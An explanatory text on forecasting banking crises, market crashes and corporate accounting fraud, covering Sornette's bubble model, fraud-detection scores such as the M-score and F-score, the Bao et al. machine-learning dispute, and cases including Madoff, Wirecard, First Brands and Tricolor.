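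Whether a regulator should act depends on the cost of acting and the expected saving. Suppose making banks hold more capital costs the country 0.5 percent of a year's output and would reduce the damage from a crisis by 2 percent of output. After a red alarm the expected saving is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 percent, so acting is worthwhile. After a yellow alarm it is only 0.40 percent, so the regulator should wait or take a cheaper step. Most alarms of both kinds are false, so even a regulator who follows this policy will usually raise capital requirements when no crisis follows.

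The costs in this example are invented, and Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues say that nobody has good estimates of how much such measures achieve. They found that four years after a red alarm that was followed by a crisis, output was 9 to 10 percent below the country's usual path, while after a false alarm it was within about 2 percent of that path. This suggests that booms without a crisis rarely end badly, but it does not measure the harm a regulator would do by cutting a harmless boom short.

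The alarm also gives a poor idea of timing. A business red zone typically appears about three years before the crisis, and the chance that the crisis starts in the first year is only 13 percent. The warning usually leaves enough time to strengthen the banks, but it is little use to an investor who wants to know which month to sell.

If a warning leads regulators to raise capital requirements and this prevents a crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm and makes the rule look worse.

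### 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Nothing that happened over the weekend seemed to justify it. Investors had been worrying about the US trade deficit, a proposed tax change that would discourage takeovers, and a quarrel between the American and German governments over interest rates and the dollar. The broader S&P 500 had already lost about 10 percent in the previous three trading days, and it fell another 20.5 percent on Monday.

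The formula P = D/(r − g) prices a share from its dividend D, the return r that investors require and the dividend growth rate g. If dividends grow at 2 percent a year and investors initially require a return of 7 percent, that required return would have had to jump to about 8.3 percent in one day to explain a price fall of 20.5 percent. Shiller sent questionnaires to investors that week, and respondents rated the earlier price falls as more important than any news item.

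Part of the selling was automatic, because many large funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more as prices fall. If a 5 percent fall makes such funds sell enough to push prices down another 3 percent, they must sell again, and so on. A presidential commission later found that their sales were a large part of Monday's trading. Anyone who had added up the money that followed the strategy could have known that the market was fragile, much as a forecaster can know that the air is ready for thunderstorms, but they could not have worked out the day of the crash from that total.

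Today's forecasting rules would not have warned of the October 1987 crash. After Friday's fall of about 5 percent, a GARCH model would have forecast a typical move of around 2 percent on Monday, a tenth of what happened. Greenwood, Shleifer and You list no industry run-up between October 1980 and October 1992. Shares in general had risen by nearly 40 percent between January and late August 1987, but a rule based on industries rising far ahead of the market cannot detect a boom in the whole market. The crash did little lasting damage. The S&P 500 finished the year slightly higher than it had started, and no recession followed.

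### Sornette's search for a date

It is hard to publish the correct date of a crash, because competing traders who believed the date would sell before it. A forecast of higher odds can stay accurate after publication because it leaves investors unsure whether to sell or hold on for further gains.

The physicist Didier Sornette has tried for three decades to forecast dates anyway. In the version he published in 2000 with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit, traders imitate one another, and as the imitation spreads, a few sales become more likely to set off a wave of selling. Let h be the chance of a crash on a given day and κ the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. Traders who know the danger will hold the shares only if the price rises fast enough on ordinary days to make up for it, which takes a daily rise of about

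κ × h

If a crash would cost 25 percent and its chance is 0.1 percent a day, the price has to rise by 0.025 percent a day. When the chance reaches 1 percent, the price has to rise by 0.25 percent a day, enough to double in just over a year. Rising danger therefore makes the price accelerate. Sornette and his colleagues add that the imitation comes in waves, which gives the full formula for the price p at time t:

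ln p = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

T is the critical time, when a crash is most likely, and A is the logarithm of the price at that moment. B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price rises ever more steeply as T approaches. With m = 0.5, it grows four times as fast one month before T as it did sixteen months before. The cosine adds oscillations, each shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω), which is about 2 when ω is 9. C sets their size and φ their starting point.

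In principle, a forecaster can calculate the date from the shrinking cycles. Suppose the oscillation peaks in months 0, 8 and 12. The gaps are 8 and 4 months, so the next ones should be 2 months, 1 month and so on, which puts the critical time in month 16. But share prices are noisy, and an error of one month in the third peak shifts this forecast by three to five months. If chance moves that peak to month 13, the same arithmetic gives month 21, and if chance moves it to month 11, the result is month 13.

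Sornette deserves credit for publishing forecasts that could be proved wrong. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that US shares would rise until about early 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. Instead, they rose strongly through 2003. On 10 July 2009 he and other colleagues forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August, about a week after that window, and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month.

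In November 2009 Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began a more careful test, the Financial Bubble Experiment. The group wrote its forecasts in a document, published only the document's digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the text, and released the document six months later. The fingerprint proved that the group had not rewritten the forecasts, and the delay kept traders from reacting to them. The forecasts were hard to score, because whether a bubble ended depends on how large a fall has to be to count. The price of gold, one of the assets in the first round, fell by about a tenth in December 2009 and then reached new records in May 2010.

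Critics see a deeper problem in the formula's seven adjustable numbers, which let it fit the waves that often appear in random prices, especially when the researcher already knows when the crash came. The 1987 crash is one of Sornette's main examples, but in 2006 George Chang and James Feigenbaum found that S&P 500 data from before it contained almost no information about ω, which sets how quickly the cycles shrink. The model also accepts that a bubble may fade without a crash, so a quiet ending does not refute it. A few near misses and some clear failures are too little evidence that the method can date crashes better than the simpler rule that they often follow steep rises.

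### How much a few dozen cases can show

The odds of a crash or crisis are better established than its date, but they too rest on few events. Of the 15 US industries that rose by 150 percent, 12 crashed. Even if these cases were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 96 percent. They were not independent, because crashes cluster in time. The 21 crashes after run-ups of 100 percent fall into about eight groups by date, including four industries in 1928 and 1929 and five around 2000. Banking crises cluster too, and many of the 50 in the sample date from 2007 and 2008.

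The older cases may also be poor guides because lending has changed. In the data up to 2000, a rise in business debt of 6.7 percent of GDP over three years put a country in the top fifth, but in the full data the threshold is 9 percent. More governments insure bank deposits than in 1950, and regulators require banks to hold more capital. Much lending has moved to funds and other non-bank firms. A rule based on bank-centred crises may give too many alarms for safer banks and too few for the new lenders. More years of data would help only slowly, because each decade adds only a handful of crises and the system keeps changing.

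### The warning of November 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, makes a forecast of this kind about AI. The Bank warns that companies are financing AI investment in ways that are "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. It thinks several weaknesses are now more likely to cause trouble at the same time. It also says that share prices still look too high on some measures, even after recent falls. It had called them stretched in July as well, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026).

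According to the Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. Their debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion. In the week before the report, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, part of which they have since regained.

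"Circular" refers to deals in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that buys its chips, or guarantees what the chips will be worth when the buyer pledges them for a loan. If demand for AI disappoints, the chipmaker loses sales just as its investment falls in value and it has to pay on the guarantee. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said on 9 November that AI investment would threaten financial stability if markets overvalue its returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust in the technology (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

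The United States looks less at risk under the red-zone rule. According to *Fed Report: AI Pushes Up Share Valuations* (Fan, 2026), which summarises the Federal Reserve's report of November 2026, business debt is slowly falling relative to GDP, household debt is falling too, and house prices are growing slowly. The country therefore meets neither of the rule's debt conditions. Even all the public debt raised for advanced computing, about $1.1 trillion, equals only some 3.5 percent of a year's US output, while the rule requires business debt to rise by 9 percent in three years.

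The rule may miss the danger because it counts loans and bonds but not leases and guarantees, which make up much of what worries the Bank. The crash rule for industries is also worth checking for AI-related industries, because in the past about half the industries that doubled in price and beat the market by 100 percentage points went on to crash.

Nobody can yet say whether the Bank is right, because it gave no probability or date and did not define what would count as a crisis. If it had forecast a 40 percent chance of a crisis within three years, people would know by November 2029 whether one had happened, but either outcome would be consistent with the forecast. Judging whether the Bank's warnings are calibrated would take dozens of them, each with a stated probability and deadline.

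## Accounting fraud: which firms are at risk, and when fraud surfaces

Managers commit accounting fraud when they knowingly publish false figures, for instance by recording sales that never took place or hiding debts. Forecasters can try to estimate how much fraud there is, when it becomes more common, which companies are most likely to be committing it, and on what day a particular fraud will come to light. Their answers become less accurate in that order. Researchers can estimate the total to within a factor of about two. They can identify groups of companies in which fraud is several times more common than usual, although most companies in those groups are honest. Nobody can forecast the day on which a particular fraud will come to light.

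Fraud records are also less complete than weather records, because they include only the frauds that somebody discovered, while a rain gauge measures every storm that passes over it.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Investigators know how many companies they catch. To estimate how many commit fraud, they also need to know what share of frauds they catch:

share of companies committing fraud = share of companies caught / share of frauds caught

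If they catch 3 percent of companies, and one fraud in three, then about 9 percent of companies are committing fraud.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US audit firms, to estimate what share of frauds are caught. Its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts, admitted in October 2001 that regulators were asking questions, and went bankrupt in December. Andersen's other clients soon had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched their accounts for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues compared these companies with the clients of other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when managers could not yet have foreseen the extra scrutiny, and that came to light by the end of 2003.

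If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, the share of frauds that come to light in normal times is the rate of exposure at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's clients. The counts below are calculated from the study's totals and ratios. The SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) regulates US markets.

| Type of case | 353 former Andersen clients | 2,404 other companies | Share normally detected |
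|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, apart from clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because a new auditor looks for false accounts and may miss other kinds of deception, such as hidden price-fixing. Together, those rows give a detection rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent range of 24 to 45. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing that by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10 percent of large companies were committing fraud in any year, with a range of 7 to 14.

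That last step is open to question because it applies a detection rate from accounting cases to lawsuits, which had a higher rate of 47 percent. Using that rate gives an estimate of about 7 percent. The definition of fraud affects the estimate even more. If every correction that was more than a clerical error is counted, the same method implies that 41 percent of large companies misreport their accounts in an average year. The "frauds" in the lawsuits are also allegations, since companies nearly always settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

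Dyck and colleagues also checked whether Andersen's clients were worse than average to begin with, and found no sign of this in eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from before the collapse. From 2004 to 2006, when attention had moved on, frauds were again exposed at similar rates among former Andersen clients and other firms. If some frauds went undetected despite the scrutiny, the true figure is higher than 10 percent. It could be lower if nervous new auditors insisted on corrections that other auditors would not have required.

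### Fraud in booms

Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, studied US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. The more optimistic investors were about an industry, the more likely its companies were to commit fraud, but fraud became less common again when optimism was extreme.

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) helps explain this pattern by modelling when investors check a company's accounts. Suppose checking costs an investor 2, and investing in a bad company loses 30. In a slump, one in five companies reporting good results is bad, so the expected loss is 6 and investors check. In a boom, only one in twenty is bad, so the expected loss is 1.5 and investors trust the results, which lets managers of bad companies raise money by faking them. If investors become so optimistic that they also fund companies with poor results,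 managers have little reason to fake anything. "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud," Winton says in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*. The article's examples include the many companies that went public around 2000 without any revenue.

Frauds from the end of a boom tend to surface in the bust, because investors start checking companies again and those that covered their losses with new money can no longer raise it.

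The evidence comes mostly from one boom, and it reflects both how much fraud managers committed and how hard people looked for it. Frauds that led to lawsuits were most common in 2000 and 2001, at 4.8 percent of large companies, and the rate had halved by 2004 and 2005. Part of the peak may be due to the searching that followed Enron. Regulators can still use the pattern to decide when to look harder, as they might use the odds of a banking crisis after a credit boom, but not to decide which companies to look at.

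### Eight ratios and a cut-off

The best-known way of choosing companies to examine is the M-score, which the accounting professor Messod Daniel Beneish published in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). The score combines measures of the distortions that manipulation leaves in the accounts with measures of conditions that might tempt managers to manipulate. Beneish fitted its weights to 74 known manipulators and more than 2,300 other companies.

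| Ratio | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | Customers' unpaid bills as a share of sales, this year / last year | 0.920 |
| Gross margin | Gross profit as a share of sales, last year / this year | 0.528 |
| Asset quality | Share of assets that are neither short-term nor physical, this year / last year | 0.404 |
| Sales growth | Sales, this year / last year | 0.892 |
| Depreciation | Rate at which the company writes down equipment, last year / this year | 0.115 |
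| Overheads | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year / last year | −0.172 |
| Debt | Debt as a share of assets, this year / last year | −0.327 |
| Accruals | (Profit − cash from operations) / total assets | 4.679 |

To get M, an analyst multiplies each ratio by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 4.84. The probability of manipulation is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below M. A company whose accounts look the same as last year's, with no accruals, has an M of −2.48 and a probability of 0.7 percent. The CFA Institute (2013) gives a cut-off of −1.78, which corresponds to 3.8 percent. Other analysts use about −2.2.

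Suppose a company has assets of 100, and its sales rise from 100 to 130 while its customers' unpaid bills rise from 10 to 19.5. Unpaid bills have gone from 10 to 15 percent of sales, so the first ratio is 1.5. Profit exceeds cash received by 5, and the other ratios have not changed. Then

M = −2.48 + 0.92 × 0.5 + 0.892 × 0.3 + 4.679 × 0.05 = −1.52

The company's unpaid bills put it above the cut-off, because invented sales leave bills that nobody pays. But its estimated chance of manipulation is only 6 percent, and the bills may be late because it gave new customers more time to pay. An honest company that doubled its sales and changed nothing else would score −1.59 and also be flagged. Dyck and colleagues found that about 60 percent of large US companies scored above −2.2 from 1998 to 2000.

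In 1998, students at Cornell University calculated Enron's M-score and concluded that the company was probably manipulating its earnings, while Wall Street analysts were still recommending the shares. Beneish says his model also flagged Enron before its collapse, when he was consulting for Arthur Andersen, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, where he teaches. The students were right, but Enron's shares more than tripled before they peaked in August 2000. Anyone who had sold them short in 1998 would have lost heavily for two years before the price began to fall.

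The evidence for the M-score goes beyond one famous success. In *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns*, Beneish, Lee and Nichols (2013) found that companies with high scores later had lower stock returns, in data that Beneish had not used to build the model. This held for both large and small companies, and for stocks that had recently done well or badly.

### A machine that recognised repeat offenders

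When the SEC acts against a company over false accounts, it publishes an enforcement release. Dechow (2011) and three co-authors collected 2,190 of these releases and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. They then built the F-score, which estimates the risk of misstatement from seven variables, including changes in unpaid customer bills and in inventories. A company with an F-score of 1 is as likely as the average company to be misstating its accounts, and analysts often treat 1.4 as a warning. Only about 0.7 percent of annual accounts lead to a release, so a score of 1.4 means about a 0.9 percent chance of one.

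Dechow and her co-authors warn that the SEC rarely accuses innocent companies but misses many guilty ones, and that it may favor cases in which the share price collapsed. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, notes that no enforcement release was directed specifically at Enron. A formula fitted to the releases therefore predicts SEC enforcement, which is only a rough guide to which companies cheat.

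In 2020 Yang Bao, Bin Ke and three colleagues reported that machine learning did much better. Their model used 28 raw figures from the annual accounts, because such data are available cheaply for any listed company (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). It combined many small decision trees, each built to focus on cases that earlier trees had got wrong. For each year from 2003 to 2008 they flagged the 1 percent of companies with the highest scores. The model caught 16 cases of fraud, compared with 9 for Dechow's formula.

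A fraud often lasts several years, which makes this kind of test easy to get wrong. If the training data mark a company's 2001 accounts as fraudulent, the model may flag its 2003 accounts because it recognises the company. Bao and colleagues said they had relabelled the earlier years of such frauds as honest to prevent this. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that the relabelling missed 17 of the 413 fraud cases. Their records had a missing year, and the data set gave the years before and after the gap different case numbers, as if they were separate frauds.

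One of the 17 was the car-parts maker Delphi, whose accounts were false from 2000 to 2004. The model trained on Delphi's earlier years and then flagged Delphi in 2003 and 2004. Ten of the model's 16 correct flags came from the 17 cases. When Walker restored the original case numbers, the model made only 9 correct flags, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 4.5 percent to 2.5 percent, slightly below the older method's 2.6 percent.

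Bao, Ke and colleagues first defended their results in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, then published a correction in 2022 that attributed the problem to a coding error. In the corrected figures, as Gow reports them, the model catches 10 cases and Dechow's formula catches 8. The model is still better than the formula at ranking all companies by risk, but it does 13 percent worse on a measure that rewards putting frauds near the top of the list, where an investigator would start. Gow argues that this overturns the main finding and that the journal should retract the paper. He also doubts that the relabelling was accidental. The journal investigated possible misconduct and closed the case in 2023, after its reviewers judged that misconduct had not been definitively established. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct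 Investigation*, complains that the journal never examined how the error arose.

Even the corrected test uses some hindsight. The SEC published its release on Delphi in 2006, so nobody could have used it to train a model in 2003. Bao and colleagues left a two-year gap between the training data and the test, but an earlier version of their paper put the average delay before a release at five years.

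Newer work looks for signs of fraud that can be detected with less data. Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers in many naturally occurring sets of figures begin with 1, and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. *Catch me if you can* (Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues, 2025) builds a fraud score on this law and compares it with the F-score. The new score needs few specific accounting items, so analysts can calculate it for more companies.

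### Why most flags are wrong

The rarity of fraud limits even the better scores. Suppose 50 of 5,000 listed companies are committing fraud, and a test catches 70 percent of them but wrongly flags 15 percent of honest companies. It would flag 35 fraudulent companies and about 740 honest ones, so fewer than 5 percent of the flags would be right. The test is still useful, because a flagged company is more than four times as likely as the average company to be committing fraud. But for half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only 35 honest companies, or 0.7 percent of them.

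Some of the apparent false alarms may be real frauds. If the 50 are only the frauds that came to light, and Dyck and colleagues are right that two in three stay hidden, there are another 100. If the test also caught 70 percent of those, 105 of its roughly 777 flags would be correct, or nearly one in seven. Nobody could confirm 70 of those 105, because the frauds never surface.

Beneish and Patrick Vorst compared seven fraud models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*. Even the best gave more than 100 false alarms for each fraud it caught. In an example from the Kelley School, the newer models would catch 42 of the 60 frauds among 10,000 companies and wrongly flag 3,976 other companies.

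The value of such a list depends on who uses it. An auditor has to investigate every flag. If each investigation cost $500,000, clearing the 777 flags in the first example would cost $389 million, or $11 million for each of the 35 frauds. Beneish and Vorst conclude that all seven models are too expensive for auditors. They find that the M-score, and the F-score with a strict cut-off, are worthwhile for investors, who can avoid the flagged shares at little cost. Several of the models also work well for regulators, because they open only as many investigations as they have staff for.

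### Madoff: the check nobody made

Evidence about one company can be strong enough to overcome a low base rate. Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, used some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals and invested almost none of the money. His fund published no accounts from which anyone could have calculated an M-score. But Harry Markopolos, an options specialist in Boston, studied its reported returns and concluded that they were impossible. He took his analysis to the SEC in 2000 and later submitted further analysis several times.

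Madoff said that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit both gains and losses. Markopolos pointed out that this strategy's returns should rise and fall partly with the market, and Madoff's hardly did. There were also too few options on the exchange for a fund of that size. Markopolos noted in his 2005 submission that the fund had reported only seven losing months, all with small losses, in fourteen and a half years. If a good fund loses money in one month out of five, and each month is independent, the chance of seven or fewer losing months in 174 is about one in a billion.

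The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out several examinations and investigations. Its staff caught Madoff in contradictions but never checked with an outside party whether the trades had taken place. On one day in January 2005, the statements of one group of clients showed about $2.5 billion in large-company shares, while the clearing house that holds such shares had less than $18 million of them in the account of Madoff's firm. Madoff gave SEC investigators the number of that account in 2006 and expected them to uncover the fraud within days, but they did not follow it up.

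The fraud surfaced in December 2008, when frightened clients asked for about $7 billion back and Madoff could not pay. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. Markopolos had identified the fraud eight years earlier, but he could not tell from his analysis when clients would ask for their money back.

When a fraud surfaces usually depends on what someone with inside knowledge decides to do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, and the usual monitors, such as investors, auditors and the SEC, were not enough. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward. None of this appears in a company's accounts. In the example with 5,000 companies,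 4.5 percent of flagged companies have a fraud that comes to light. If that is equally likely to happen on any trading day over the next two years, the chance for a given flagged company on a given day is about 1 in 11,000.

### First Brands and Tricolor

Two American companies, Tricolor and First Brands, collapsed within three weeks of each other in September 2025. Tricolor sold used cars on credit, mostly to people with poor credit records, and First Brands made car parts. Both were private and had borrowed heavily against collateral, which was customers' car loans at Tricolor and included customers' unpaid bills at First Brands.

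In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Tricolor's chief executive, Daniel Chu, and its chief operating officer with fraud. They allege that the company pledged the same car loans to more than one lender and altered records to make bad loans look acceptable. They say it claimed about $2.2 billion of collateral in August 2025 but had about $1.4 billion. Two former finance executives had already pleaded guilty when prosecutors announced the charges.

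In January 2026, prosecutors charged Patrick James, the founder of First Brands, alleging that he obtained billions of dollars in loans by deception between 2018 and 2025, according to Parlato's *Who Really Killed First Brands?* (2026), a series sceptical of the government's case. James denies wrongdoing. A later instalment, *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5*, puts the company's debts at $11 billion and reports that two executives have confessed. In June 2026, it was still disputed whether James directed the fraud or merely owned the company. A Texas bankruptcy judge has since rejected the company's plan to pay some creditors from the proceeds of future lawsuits and ordered the company liquidated, according to Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*.

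The standard scores would have been little help, since outsiders could not see the accounts of either company. As with Madoff, the useful check was to compare records held in different places. Two lenders comparing their lists of Tricolor's cars would have found the same vehicle numbers on both, but each lender had only its own list, and competing lenders don't usually exchange them. First Brands collapsed after it tried to refinance about $6 billion of loans in the summer of 2025. Investors first asked for an independent review of its earnings, and within about two months the company was bankrupt.

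### Staying under the cut-off

Trading signals weaken after publication because traders act on them. Fraud tests can weaken too, because the people they are meant to catch can read the formula. The company with an M-score of −1.52 could sell 6.5 of its unpaid bills to a bank just before the end of its financial year. Unpaid bills would return to 10 percent of sales, cash would rise by 6.5, and accruals would fall from 5 to −1.5:

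M = −2.48 + 0.892 × 0.3 − 4.679 × 0.015 = −2.28

That is below both cut-offs, although the company's sales are no more genuine than before. Enron did something similar on a much larger scale when it disguised bank loans as energy trades, so borrowed money appeared in its accounts as cash from its business.

Fang, Li and colleagues argue that when regulators concentrate on the most fraudulent companies, others can be more aggressive in their accounting, so frauds that would otherwise have been scattered over time come in waves. The researchers report evidence that fits this. If they are right, enforcement changes when fraud happens without eliminating it, which makes past waves less useful for predicting the next one.

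So far the M-score has lasted better than many trading signals. According to the Kelley School, it flagged the Chinese drug company Kangmei in 2017, eighteen years after Beneish published the formula and during a fraud that ran from 2016 to 2018. One likely reason it has lasted is that a manager trying to evade it needs another false entry or another cooperative bank to disguise each ratio, and every helper is a possible whistleblower. Nobody knows how many managers have succeeded, because they are missing from the data.

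Fraud is harder, but not impossible, to hide from someone who compares a company's figures with another party's records. The German payments company Wirecard satisfied its auditors for years with documents showing €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines told the auditors that the documents were fake, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.
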